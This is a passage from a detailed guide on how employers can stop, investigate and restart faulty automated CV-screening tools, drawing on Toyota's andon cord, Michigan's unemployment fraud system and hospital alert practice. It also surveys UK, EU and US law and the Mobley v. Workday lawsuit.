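Much of this account comes from testimony in a lawsuit that the two officials eventually won. Sutton (2023), writing for the appeal court in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, ruled that the remaining plaintiffs had not shown a breach of clearly established law. That ruling concerned the officials' legal liability and did not change the agency's own error figures.

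### Five possible holders

An employer can give the power to stop to several people, and each has a weakness.

| Holder | Knowledge of the fault | Speed | Independence from hiring targets | Protection from reprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Has the application open | Minutes | Good, unless also a recruiter | Weak |
| Head of recruitment | Knows the jobs, hears of faults second-hand | Hours | Poor | Fair |
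| Compliance or risk officer | Needs a briefing | Hours | Good | Good, if their manager is outside recruitment |
| Joint panel with worker representatives | Needs a briefing | Days | Good | Good |
| Vendor | Knows the software but not the job | Hours, if it accepts that there is a fault | Poor | Risks losing the customer |

Many employers would give the authority to stop automated screening to the head of recruitment, who knows the vacancies and already manages the tool. But a stop slows hiring, and senior managers often judge the head of recruitment by how quickly vacancies fill. Like the director in Michigan, this person could stop the system but would have a reason to believe that nothing was wrong.

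A compliance officer has less to lose from a stop but may not understand what the reviewers found. The employer can fix this with a one-page report that shows the application, the standard and the tool's decision. It is harder to protect a reviewer, particularly a freelancer, whom the employer can punish by not sending more work.

Worker representatives on a panel make it harder for managers to suppress a finding, but a panel takes time to convene. The representatives also speak for current employees, and rejected applicants have no one on the panel to represent them. A panel is therefore more useful for approving restarts and hearing complaints of reprisal than for stopping a tool quickly.

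The vendor may be the only party that can see the same fault at several employers. Some pymetrics models served more than one company, so a fault found at one could affect applicants to another. The vendor should be able to stop its own tool, but an employer shouldn't rely on it to do so, because the vendor may lose business if it admits a fault.

The best arrangement is probably to let any reviewer stop automated rejections and to make the compliance officer responsible for the response. The compliance officer needs a deputy for absences. When the count reaches the limit the employer has set, the coordinator should stop the tool without asking anyone whether the limit is still sensible.

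### Why restarting should be harder than stopping

Stopping too late harms applicants much more than stopping needlessly. The fault in the earlier example raises the wrong-rejection rate from 5% to 15%, which adds 32 wrong rejections each working day. If the reviewer has to wait three days for a manager's approval, another 96 people lose their chance. A needless one-day stop makes that day's 320 rejected applicants wait an extra day for their answer.

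Most employers should accept five needless stops for every useful one, because the five would delay 1,600 answers by a day and the useful one would spare 96 people a wrong rejection.

A mistaken stop is also discovered quickly, because somebody investigates and finds nothing wrong. If the employer mistakenly keeps the tool running, it harms rejected applicants and may never hear from them again. For the same reason, restarting the tool should require the agreement of at least two people, including one who isn't responsible for filling the vacancies.

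The objection is that the most anxious reviewer will decide for everyone. If each of five reviewers has a 2% chance of calling a needless stop in a given week, at least one will do so in about 10% of weeks, or about five times a year. Each stop disrupts hiring, and after several needless ones, managers may ignore the next. An employer can use a method from Toyota's factories to limit this problem without requiring approval for a stop.

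### How Toyota's cord works, and why Ford's workers didn't pull theirs

When a worker at Toyota pulls the cord to report a problem, the line stops only if a supervisor can't resolve it first. According to Lean Blog's *What Toyota's 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026), pulling the cord lights a lamp and a supervisor hurries over, while the line keeps moving to a fixed position where each station has completed one job. This gives the supervisor time to act and keeps the stations synchronized if the line does stop.

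The supervisor has perhaps 5 to 30 seconds, according to Lean Blog (2026), which cites Liker and Meier's *The Toyota Way Fieldbook*. If the supervisor solves the problem in that time and pulls the cord again, the line doesn't stop, and most pulls end this way. Otherwise the line stops automatically, without anyone's approval.

An employer can give reviewers a button that holds all unsent rejection notices when they suspect a serious fault. The compliance officer then has until the end of the next working day to have someone try to reproduce the fault. If it doesn't recur, the notices go out. If it does, or if the compliance officer doesn't respond in time, automated rejections stop. A false alarm delays the notices by about a day, and a busy or reluctant manager can't keep the tool running by ignoring the alert.

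The responder needs enough free time to answer calls promptly. Lean Blog's *Where Was Toyota's First Andon Cord?* (2026) explains that Toyota's team leaders are not supposed to spend every second making parts. They stay available for calls and investigate the causes of earlier ones in quiet periods. A compliance officer whose day is full of meetings would miss many of the deadlines, and the tool would stop needlessly.

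Workers may rarely use a cord even when one is installed. In 2007, BBC News' *The triumph of lean production* reported that workers at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, pulled the cord 2,000 times a week, while workers at Ford's new truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, pulled theirs twice a week. Gemba Academy, citing Toyota's virtual tour, gives a higher figure for the Kentucky plant, 5,000 pulls a day. The sources don't explain why the two Toyota figures differ, but even the lower one is a thousand times Ford's.

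Ford prepared by working with former Georgetown staff for a couple of years before the plant opened and by creating a team leader role, according to Lean Blog's *Did Ford's Andon Cord Problem Ever Get Fixed?* (2026). The BBC blamed generations of mistrust between workers and managers. That is a journalist's explanation, not one tested by experiment, but it fits Toyota's own experience. Lean Blog's *How Toyota Leaders React to Mistakes* (2024) notes that the Toyota executive Fujio Cho's biggest surprise was that the Kentucky workers were afraid to pull the cord.

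An employer should therefore be suspicious if its reviewers never use the button. If they confirm about three wrong rejections a week and never ask in a year whether any of them share a cause, they may be afraid to ask. Managers should not count needless stops against a reviewer, and freelance reviewers should be guaranteed a number of batches so that they don't lose income over an unwelcome finding.

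### Hospital alerts and trial monitors

Virginia Mason, a medical centre in Seattle, adapted the cord for patient care. Virginia Mason Institute's *Safety Crusade* recounts an early fear that the line, once stopped, would never start again. The centre's leader, Gary Kaplan, went ahead and asked every member of the executive committee to drop what they were doing when an alert came in. He wanted executives rather than supervisors to respond so that staff would see the hospital was serious.

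Any employee can raise an alert by phone or online. *Alert system helps stop error before it harms* explains that the hospital expects them to, so a nurse who reports a danger is doing her job. In 2005 a nurse saw that a physician wasn't following the protocol for a procedure and asked him to stop. He refused, and she called an alert. Virginia Mason Institute's *Embedding a System to Protect Patient Safety* says that leaders had promised to support anyone who did this, and that the incident later encouraged other employees to trust the system.

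Staff had raised 50,000 alerts by September 2014, and Virginia Mason Institute's *Patient Safety Survey Participation Sharply Increases* reports an average of 879 a month by the end of that year. The hospital wanted more and set a goal of 1,000. These figures show that staff will raise many alerts when senior people answer them, and that a hospital can handle the volume. However, they come from the hospital's own training institute, include reports that did not stop anything, and don't show how many alerts were needless or how much harm the system prevented.

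Independence matters more in clinical trials. A data monitoring committee regularly reviews a trial's results as they accumulate, including which patients received which treatment, and advises whether to continue, change or end the trial. Morgan Lewis' *FDA Releases Guidance on Data Monitoring Committees for Clinical Trial Management* (2024) explains that the sponsor, usually the drug's maker, sets up the committee, but the committee works independently of the sponsor. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires a committee only for emergency research in which patients can't give informed consent.

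These committees usually can't stop a trial themselves. The final decision belongs to the sponsor, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA Proposes Rule to Update Clinical Trial Data Monitoring* (2024). But the FDA's draft guidance recommends that sponsors tell the agency about every committee recommendation on the product's safety. A sponsor that ignores such a recommendation would have to explain its decision to the agency.

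A hiring panel that can only recommend a stop has no such backing unless the employer creates it. Geskey's advice in Michigan was also a recommendation, and it apparently had no effect. If an employer prefers an advisory panel, it should at least require managers to answer within a day, give written reasons for refusing, and send those reasons to the board. It should also hold rejection notices until the managers answer.

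### Deciding how much to stop

The employer first has to decide which rejections to stop. In the running example, 40 requisitions each produce 40 rejections a week, and a person needs about five minutes to read an application.

| What the employer stops | Applications held per week | Hours to read them |
|---|---|---|
| One requisition | 40 | 3 |
| One model version, used for ten requisitions | 400 | 33 |
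| All automated rejections | 1,600 | 133 |

A narrow stop is much less disruptive, but it leaves applicants unprotected if the employer has misjudged where the fault lies. When the cause is unclear, stopping everything is safer, with automated screening resumed one requisition at a time as evidence comes in. If the trouble began with an update, the employer may be able to return to the previous version after checking it with the fixed set of test applications.

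The tool can keep advancing high scorers if the fault affects only low scores. If the tool might also be advancing the wrong people, someone has to read all 2,000 applications, which takes 167 hours.

### Holding the rejections and the interview places

The employer then has to suspend every action that a low score triggers. Rejection notices may already be queued, and some systems send one to every remaining applicant when a vacancy closes. Stored scores are easy to overlook. Pymetrics reused an applicant's results for up to 330 days, so a faulty score could cause a rejection months after the employer had fixed the model.

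Michigan stopped making automatic fraud findings but kept collecting money based on earlier ones. It took money from one claimant, Kristen Mendyk, until July 2016, 11 months after the automatic findings stopped. (She admitted misreporting her wages and said it was a mistake, but later signed a consent judgment that admitted fraud.) The state didn't have to suspend all collection under the automated system until a later settlement required it. Appealing didn't reliably protect people either. Grant Bauserman challenged his finding on time, but the agency still seized his tax refund in June 2015 and didn't clear him until that September, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022).

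During a stop, recruiters also shouldn't work through the tool's list of low scorers and click "reject" on each one, because the tool's scores would still determine who is rejected. The software should hide the scores until people have read the applications.

The employer also needs to keep interview places available for held applicants. Suppose a vacancy has ten places and the tool has already filled seven when the stop begins. If recruiters give the last three to high scorers during the investigation, no place is left for a held applicant who turns out to be suitable. The employer can keep those three places open or promise to add more later. Adding places is better when interviewers have time, because the people who have already advanced don't have to wait. If the employer can do neither, it should pause the whole vacancy, even though the job will stay unfilled for longer.

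### Finding and contacting people already rejected

Some people will have been wrongly rejected before the stop. The employer should re-review decisions back to the last sound sample, but a sample with a normal count isn't necessarily sound. In the ten invented weeks charted earlier, the fault began in week 7 and the CUSUM chart signalled in week 10. Week 8's sample had only four wrong rejections, which looked normal. An employer that treated it as sound would skip weeks 7 and 8, missing about 160 people affected by the fault.

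The chart gives a better starting point. It last showed zero in week 6, so the fault probably began in week 7. The employer should check this estimate by reading another 60 applications from week 6. If the tool's records show when someone changed a rule or version, that date is more reliable than the chart.

Reading all 6,400 rejections from weeks 7 to 10 takes 533 hours. If reviewers have traced the fault to a file format that affects 32 applications a week, they need to read only 128, which takes about 11 hours. Tracing causes each week saves a lot of work later. In Michigan's 2017 review of cases with staff involvement, 72% of the reversals came from the practice of averaging wages over a quarter, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Anyone who had understood that practice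 in 2013 could have searched for the cases it affected.

The longer a stop is delayed, the more decisions have to be reviewed again. Lean Blog's *Thirty Years Later, "Keep the Line Running" Is Still the Message* (2026) contrasts Toyota's stops of a few seconds with a truck plant in Sterling Heights that stopped entirely to work through a backlog of trucks it had already built wrong. Michigan finished reviewing nearly two years of automated decisions about two years after it switched its system off.

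If there isn't enough time to read everything, the employer should start with vacancies that are still open, where a correction is most useful. It also needs to plan for the extra interviews. At a wrong-rejection rate of 10%, the 6,400 rejections would include 640 suitable people, half of whom the tool would have missed even without the new fault. A normal week has only 400 interviews. Spreading the 640 over four weeks would add 160 interviews a week, or fewer if some people have lost interest or found other work.

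The message to wrongly rejected applicants should say that the employer made a mistake, that their applications are open again, and whom they can call. It shouldn't ask them to reapply, since the screening tool might reject them again. If someone else has already taken the job, the employer can offer an interview for the next similar vacancy, though it can't honestly promise a job to someone it hasn't interviewed.

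Finding people can be difficult. Michigan posted questionnaires to online accounts that many people had stopped checking, and when it mailed Mendyk a new decision in October 2016, the letter came back as undeliverable. An employer should try both email and phone, allow at least a couple of weeks for a reply, and not treat silence after one attempt as a withdrawal.

A correction that comes too late may do little good. Michigan accused Carmelita Colvin of fraud in 2014, and in 2017 a sheriff's office turned her down for a job because of the charge and the debt. A judge didn't dismiss her case until early 2020. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that the courts approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 claimants only in January 2024, more than eight years after the lawsuit began. Wrongly rejected job applicants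 usually lose much less, but a vacancy may close within weeks.

### Reading 1,600 applications by hand

While automated rejections are off, people have to read the applications. At five minutes each, 1,600 applications a week take about 133 hours, which is nearly four people reading for 35 hours each. Few people can read CVs carefully all day, so five is more realistic. At the freelance rates of $25 to $50 an hour mentioned earlier, the reading would cost about $3,300 to $6,700 a week.

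Suppose the employer can find only 40 hours of staff time a week. Staff read 480 applications a week, and another 1,120 go unread. After three weeks, 3,360 people are waiting, and hiring managers are complaining that they have seen hardly any candidates. The tool could clear the backlog in minutes, so managers will be tempted to declare the fault fixed and switch it back on. If they do, the tool will reject many of the people the stop was supposed to protect.

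Michigan had made it harder to go back to having people decide cases. According to Charette, the new system was meant to save money by cutting more than 400 workers, about a third of the agency's staff. Undark reports that the agency laid off hundreds of people who had investigated fraud. Officials considering a stop in 2014 would have had to work out who would decide the cases.

An employer should identify its readers before it needs them and give them some practice with the scoring guides. The readers might include recruiters from other departments, hiring managers and former reviewers. If repairs usually take two weeks, the plan has to cover 267 hours.

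It can also reduce the reading. If half of the 1,600 held applicants lack a stated requirement that a person can check in one minute, checking them all takes 27 hours and reading the remaining 800 takes 67, or about 93 hours in total. Closing popular vacancies to new applications would reduce the hours further.

If there still aren't enough readers, the employer can read the held applications in random order until it has filled the interview places. It should then tell the remaining applicants that the places are full and that nobody assessed their applications. This will disappoint people, but every application has the same chance of being read, and nobody is rejected because of a faulty score.

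### Testing the tool before restarting it

The employer should set the conditions for restarting in advance, to prevent an early restart and to reassure people who fear, as some did at Virginia Mason, that a stop will never end. Before a restart, the original failure should no longer occur, and the fixed set of test applications should give the expected results. Both tests are quick, but neither shows how the repaired tool will treat the full range of real applicants.

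The manual reading provides a better test. After one week of a full stop, the employer has human decisions on 1,600 applications that the faulty tool would have rejected. It can give a random half to the vendor to help with the repair, withhold the other 800, and run those through the repaired tool to see how many suitable people it still rejects. This is roughly as informative as three months of weekly samples. The five-minute readings are less careful than a normal review, so a second person should check each case where the reader and the repaired tool disagree.

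The compliance officer and a reviewer, preferably the one who raised the fault, should both sign the decision to restart. The head of recruitment can argue for restarting but shouldn't be able to order it alone. If the officer and the reviewer can't agree, the joint panel can decide, since a delay of a few days matters less than it did at the start, now that the manual process is running. Rejection notices should stay on hold for the first two weeks after the restart, as they would after any other change to the tool.

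Some tools shouldn't restart at all. Michigan never brought back fully automatic fraud findings, and since August 2015 only trained staff have made them.

### What the vendor contract must allow

An employer can do very little to stop automated rejections if only the vendor can suspend them. The contract should let the employer suspend rejections itself, at any hour, for one requisition, one model version or everything. During a suspension, the system must keep accepting applications, and staff must be able to open the original files. The contract should also waive any minimum-use fee during a suspension so that the employer isn't charged for being careful.

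So that the employer can re-review rejected applicants, the vendor should store the score, model version and reason for each decision for at least as long as the employer might need them, and let the employer export them in bulk. The vendor should give notice of updates, keep the previous version ready to use, and provide a way to run test applications without creating real rejections. It should also be required to tell the employer promptly when another customer finds a fault in a model the two share.

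The contract also has to specify who is responsible for each rule. In Michigan, the software company FAST wrote the code, but an agency witness testified that the agency alone controlled the rules for finding fraud. FAST and CSG argued in court that they had not caused the claimants' injuries, and Undark found no one in the available court documents who accepted responsibility for the system. An employer that sets the cut-off and a vendor that supplies the model could have the same dispute while the tool keeps rejecting people. The employer should therefore have the right to suspend the tool without first proving who is at fault.

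The employer should try the switch before it signs the contract and about once a year after that. It can suspend one requisition for an afternoon, submit a few test applications that would normally fail, and see whether any still get a rejection.

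## What the law requires of review and of stopping

Many data protection rules depend on whether a person was meaningfully involved in each decision. An employer that reads 60 of a week's 1,600 rejected applications is monitoring its screening tool, but that sample can't satisfy those rules for the 1,540 people whose applications nobody opened. Discrimination law applies whether a person or a machine made the decision.

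None of the laws in this table requires an employer to read a random sample of rejected applications, and only the EU's AI Act requires that somebody be able to stop the tool.

| Law | Applies to recruitment from | Checks on the tool | Human review of applications | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | 5 February 2026 | None specified | On request, if the decision was solely automated | No |
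| EU GDPR, Article 22 | May 2018 | None specified | In each decision, with narrow exceptions | No |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | 2 December 2027 | Monitoring | Trained overseers for the system | Yes |
| California employment regulations | 1 October 2025 | Voluntary, but relevant in court | No | No |
| California privacy regulations | 1 January 2027 | Needed for one exception | One way to avoid the duties | No |
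| New York City Local Law 144 | July 2023 | Yearly bias audit | No | No |

### Every candidate, or a right to challenge

The UK GDPR, Britain's general data protection law, used to prohibit most significant decisions made without human involvement. Articles 22A to 22D replaced that prohibition on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that they do not apply retroactively. An employer may now reject applicants automatically if it provides certain safeguards. According to Mondaq's *UK Data Protection And Privacy Reform Goes Live* (2026), the prohibition remains for decisions involving special category data, which includes data about ethnicity and health.

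A decision is solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved in it. Under the ICO's test, someone must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect, and must have the authority, discretion and competence to change it. A weekly reviewer who opens an application after the rejection notice has gone out fails that test, however carefully they read it. If the employer holds the notices until after the review and lets reviewers reinstate applicants, the 60 decisions they review may pass, but the other 1,540 are still solely automated.

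The ICO says human involvement "must be applied to every candidate, not just those who score highly". It gives the example of a recruiter who reviews every score, profile and set of responses, can also consult material such as CVs, and then decides about each person. The specialists who helped configure the scoring model don't count as human involvement, because they finished their work long before anyone applied. By the same reasoning, a manager who sets the cut-off isn't involved in the rejections that follow from it.

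In the running example, reading all 1,600 rejected applications takes about 133 hours a week at five minutes each. The employer can avoid this by letting the tool decide and applying the safeguards in Article 22C. It must then tell applicants about the decision, let them comment on it and challenge it, and have a person review it if they ask. If 2% of applicants asked, the reviews would take about five hours at ten minutes each. If 20% asked, the reviews would take about 53 hours, which is still less than reading every application, so most large employers will probably choose the safeguards.

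These safeguards help only the applicants who use them, and an applicant who doesn't know that software made the decision is unlikely to ask. The ICO considers general information, or a link to a third party's privacy policy, unlikely to be enough to inform applicants, according to Dechert's *UK Data Regulator Calls For Review Of Automated Recruitment* (2026). Applicants who ask for a review are not a random sample, so the employer still needs to review a sample of the others.

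The ICO hasn't yet finalised its guidance on automated decisions. The ICO (2026) consulted on a draft from 31 March to 29 May 2026. Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reported that the final version would follow in the summer, but ICO's *Technology*, the regulator's list of planned guidance, gave the date as winter 2026. ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still described the guidance as forthcoming. The regulator must also write a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which is unlikely to take effect before 2027, according to the same Mondaq article. Courts will have to take that code into account where it is relevant.

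The Articles already apply, so employers can't wait for either document before complying. Dechert reports that the ICO expects employers to test their tools regularly and review them for bias every month. An employer could do the monthly review just by comparing groups' selection rates, without reading any rejected applications. Reviewing a weekly sample of those applications would still be good evidence of regular testing.

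### Stricter rules on decisions in the EU

The EU kept the older approach. Article 22 of the EU GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects, and the law's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Consent is a weak basis for an employer, because an applicant who wants the job can hardly refuse.

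Calling the tool "decision support" may not exempt it from the rules on automated decisions. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score was itself an automated decision when a lender drew strongly on it. A rejected applicant could make the same argument about a screening score that managers rarely question.

Spain's data protection regulator, the AEPD, recently warned a company that planned to use AI to analyse, score and rank CVs. The company had said that a human would always make the final decision. The AEPD replied that this person must be able to assess the score critically and reach an independent conclusion, according to Mondaq's *AEPD Warns On Use Of AI In Recruitment And Publishes Guidance*. The warning was preventive and carried no penalty. An employer could meet this requirement by having recruiters record their own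 judgement before they see the score, but recruiters would have to do this for every applicant.

More enforcement is likely. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, has chosen automated recruitment decisions for its 2027 coordinated enforcement action, according to *Automated Recruitment* by Privacy Track, a compliance software company.

### A legal duty to stop

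The EU's AI Act directly addresses stopping automated systems. Morgan Lewis' *Changes to EU AI Act Deadlines* (2026) explains that the Act's "high-risk" category includes certain systems for recruitment and CV screening. The exceptions don't apply to systems that profile people, so most tools that score applicants will probably count as high-risk.

Article 14 is mainly about design. The provider, usually the vendor, must build the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to bring it to a halt in a safe state, using a stop button or a similar procedure. The Act doesn't define a safe state for a screening tool. The sensible reading is that applications wait for a person, since a system that still sends queued rejections hasn't really halted.

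Article 26 of the EU AI Act sets out employers' duties (European Commission, *Article 26*). Employers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A junior recruiter who needs a manager's permission to suspend the tool may therefore lack the necessary authority, although the Act lets employers decide how to organise the work and does not require that any one person be able to act alone.

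The employer must also monitor the tool according to the provider's instructions for use. Article 26 doesn't mention reading rejected applications, so whether monitoring includes this depends largely on those instructions. An employer could ask the provider to add a weekly review of a sample of rejected applications.

If the employer has reason to consider that using the tool as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the Act says it must suspend use and tell the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. This duty doesn't replace the employer's own limit on the weekly count, because different faults can trigger each. If a CUSUM chart signals because the software is losing pages from all kinds of CVs, many applicants suffer, but the fault doesn't obviously threaten a fundamental right. A single confirmed rule against women over 55 clearly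 does, even in a week with a normal count.

Stopping automated screening for only one vacancy may also cause legal trouble. Article 26 requires the employer to suspend the use of "that system" and doesn't mention suspending it for a single vacancy. An employer that stopped it for one vacancy would have to show that the risk didn't extend to the others.

Employers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. Six months is too short when a tool reuses scores older than that, as pymetrics did, because the employer could reject someone based on a score it can no longer trace. Employers should keep the logs for as long as a score can affect anyone, within the limits of data protection law.

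None of these duties applies to recruitment tools yet. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amending law delaying them took effect on 27 July. The rules for recruitment tools now start on 2 December 2027. Until then, an employer in the EU has no duty under the AI Act to suspend a faulty tool, though the GDPR and discrimination law still apply.

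### State and city rules in the United States

No general federal law requires a private American employer to have a person read an application or to be able to stop its screening tool. The main federal constraints are the laws against discrimination by race, sex, disability and age, which protect people from age discrimination once they turn 40. An applicant can claim disparate impact, meaning that a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. This doesn't require proof that anyone intended to discriminate. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give these claims low priority, but private plaintiffs can still bring them.

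California's employment regulations on automated decision systems took effect on 1 October 2025. They forbid employers to use such a system to discriminate and require them to keep its data for four years. They don't require testing, but if an applicant sues, the evidence can include whether the employer tested for bias, how well and how recently, what the results were, and how the employer responded.

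The state's separate privacy regulations cover larger businesses, and those that already use technology to replace human decisions in hiring must comply by 1 January 2027. They have to notify applicants beforehand, explain the tool's role on request, and in some cases let applicants opt out. These duties don't apply if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A weekly sample fails this test for the same reason it fails the ICO's.

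An employer can refuse opt-outs if it lets applicants appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. It can also refuse them in hiring if it uses the tool only to assess how well applicants could do the job, and the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. Several months of low counts from a weekly review would be useful evidence that the tool works.

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, allows an employer to use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has compared its results by sex, race and ethnicity within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice. Like the bias reviews in Britain, the audit can miss errors that affect every group equally. The law also doesn't require the employer to stop using a tool that gets a bad result.

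As passed, Colorado's 2024 AI act required employers to use reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, to review each high-risk system at least once a year, and to offer an appeal with human review where technically feasible. It did not require employers to review a random sample of rejected applicants or to have a stop switch. In 2025 lawmakers postponed its start to 30 June 2026 after failing to agree on a rewrite. Because the law has been unstable, an employer hiring in Colorado should confirm which text and date apply before relying on these provisions.

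### Mobley v. Workday

The American case most likely to affect these tools is a lawsuit against a vendor, the software company Workday. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's tools and was rejected every time, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). Three more people have joined him as named plaintiffs. ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* reports that one of them, Jill Hughes, says she was told in some rejections that she didn't meet a job's minimum requirements when she did. If that is right, a reviewer with the advertisement and her application could have found the error in minutes.

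In July 2024 a federal court in California held that Workday could be liable as an "agent" of the employers that use its software, according to Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024). Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim that Workday had discriminated intentionally but let the disparate impact claims proceed. In May 2025 she preliminarily approved a collective action on age discrimination, which people join by opting in. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* calls the standard for such approval a low bar.

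The ruling of 22 June 2026 decided which claims could continue. Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026) explain each part of it in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. Lin allowed claims under California's discrimination law because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. She held that Workday could be directly liable for its own part in the screening, whether or not its customers were liable, and that applicants living outside California could benefit from the law. She also allowed Hughes's claim that the tools may screen out people with health problems by using proxies such as medical leave.

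Lin dismissed a claim of discrimination against Asian Americans and struck the theory that Workday was liable as an employer for its own hiring, because the plaintiffs had added both without permission. In July she refused to let Workday immediately appeal her ruling that applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. None of these decisions found that the tools discriminate.

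The plaintiffs asked on 14 September for permission to sue on behalf of a class, which could include millions of applicants. They argue that Workday used the same screening design for all its customers, so a court can decide once whether that design discriminates. Their experts report disparities of more than 18 standard deviations for Black applicants and 15 for women, according to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast from Duane Morris, a law firm that defends employers.

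Those numbers, like the z statistic in the earlier test for adverse impact, depend heavily on how many people applied. Suppose 50% of one group and 49% of another went forward, with 1.6 million applications from each. The difference would be about 18 standard deviations, but the ratio of the two rates would be 0.98, far above the four-fifths threshold. The actual gaps may be much larger than in this example, but the standard deviations alone don't show how large they are.

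The plaintiffs also point out that many rejections arrived soon after people applied, often at night or at weekends. A rejection within minutes suggests that nobody read the application. One that arrives at 3 a.m. is weaker evidence, since a recruiter may have made the decision the previous afternoon and left the software to send the notice. A log of who opened the file, and when, would be more reliable.

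Workday filed its opposition on 10 November (Hoff, 2026, *Workday Seeks To Unwind Collective In AI Hiring Bias Suit*). Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*, a translated Reuters report, describes two filings. In the first, Workday argues that the plaintiffs haven't shown that it made hiring decisions for its customers, and that no common evidence could therefore answer that question for everyone. In the second, it asks Lin to withdraw her approval of the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined.

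The case covers three Workday features. One compares the skills in a CV with those in the advertisement, though Workday says most of its customers never used it. Another rates how well an application fits a vacancy, and the third searches for past applicants who might suit a current vacancy. Workday maintains that its tools consider only qualifications, that it tests them rigorously for bias, and that its customers control their own hiring. The 2025 order of the US District Court for the Northern District of California quotes Workday as saying that customers may "enable, disable, use, or ignore" the features.

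The pymetrics data gives some support to Workday's argument that there is no single answer, because one company built all those models and adverse impact still appeared in only some positions. But Workday's products work differently, and a class limited to one feature might be easier to defend than one covering all three.

Workday's claim that employers make the decisions also depends on what their staff do. If managers barely look at low scorers, as the ICO often suspected of British employers, the vendor's score may determine the outcome regardless of the contract. Lin is due to hear arguments on class certification on 9 March 2027.

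### Using race, sex or age to draw the sample

Sampling rejected applicants by group is a good way to find a proxy for race or age, but it requires the employer to process sensitive information, which may lead the employer to treat applicants differently.

In the UK, ethnicity and health are special category data, while age and sex are ordinary personal data. The Data Protection Act 2018 allows organisations to use several kinds of special category data to check whether groups receive equal treatment, but this permission doesn't cover decisions about particular people. Counting wrong rejections by ethnic group fits well within the permission. It is less clear whether the permission covers choosing someone's application for a second reading because of their ethnicity and then reinstating them, so an employer should take legal advice first.

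EU law gives employers no equally general permission. As first enacted in 2024, the AI Act let providers of high-risk systems use special category data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions, but didn't give the same permission to employers that use those systems. An employer in the EU may therefore have to rely on national law or ask the vendor to do the bias analysis.

American employers routinely collect race and sex data for reporting and may use it to look for adverse impact. They run a legal risk if they give some people a better chance of reinstatement because of their race. In the earlier finance example, the tool rejected 130 Black and 100 white applicants, and reviewers read 50 applications from each group. Each white applicant had a 50% chance of a second reading and each Black applicant had a 38% chance, even though the employer was looking for bias against Black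 applicants. Title VII, the main federal employment discrimination law, protects both groups on the same terms, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Ames v. Ohio* (2025).

The employer can avoid most of this problem by sampling both groups at the same rate, here about 57 Black and 43 white applicants. Or it can use selection rates only to choose the requisition, draw a random sample from all of that requisition's rejected applicants, and compare the groups after the reviewers have finished. This gives less precise results for small groups. If the reviewers find a fault, the employer should search for everyone it affected, whatever their group, and judge them all by the same written standard. Title VII also forbids adjusting test scores or using different cut-offs by race or sex.

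The employer should keep the group data from both the screening tool and the reviewers. In the UK, if a tool used ethnicity to reject someone, the decision would be discriminatory and could also fall back under the prohibition on solely automated decisions.

### When the records show that the employer knew

A weekly review leaves a dated record of what went wrong and what managers did about it, and some employers will worry that a rejected applicant's lawyer may read that record.

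A record of ordinary errors creates less legal risk than an employer might expect. American law doesn't generally forbid an employer to reject a suitable person by mistake, so a wrong-rejection rate of 5% doesn't prove that the employer broke the law. In the UK and the EU, data protection law also requires employers to take reasonable steps to correct inaccurate personal data, which could include a CV that the software misread. An employer that finds such an error and doesn't correct it is in a weaker legal position than one that never noticed it.

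An employer's legal risk is much greater if the errors fall mainly on a protected group. Under the federal age discrimination law, a court can double an applicant's back pay if the employer knew it was breaking the law or recklessly disregarded the possibility. Knowing about a racial disparity doesn't by itself prove that the employer intended it. But in a disparate impact case under Title VII, an employer can lose if it refuses an equally effective alternative that would do less harm to the group. If a review traces the harm to one unnecessary requirement, dropping that requirement may be such an alternative.

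From December 2027, the same record could also give an employer in the EU the "reason to consider" that triggers its duty to suspend. An employer that breaches its duties under Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and authorities can consider whether the breach was intentional or negligent when setting the amount.

Employers may want their lawyers to run the review so that the results stay confidential. In *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*, Maatman, Brown and Underwood report a ruling of 29 May 2026 that Workday didn't have to hand over its bias-testing data, because its lawyers had curated the data and the purpose was legal advice rather than business use. The judge also held that Workday hadn't waived this protection by mentioning the testing in a public fact sheet. Maatman and colleagues advise companies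 to put bias testing under their lawyers' direction.

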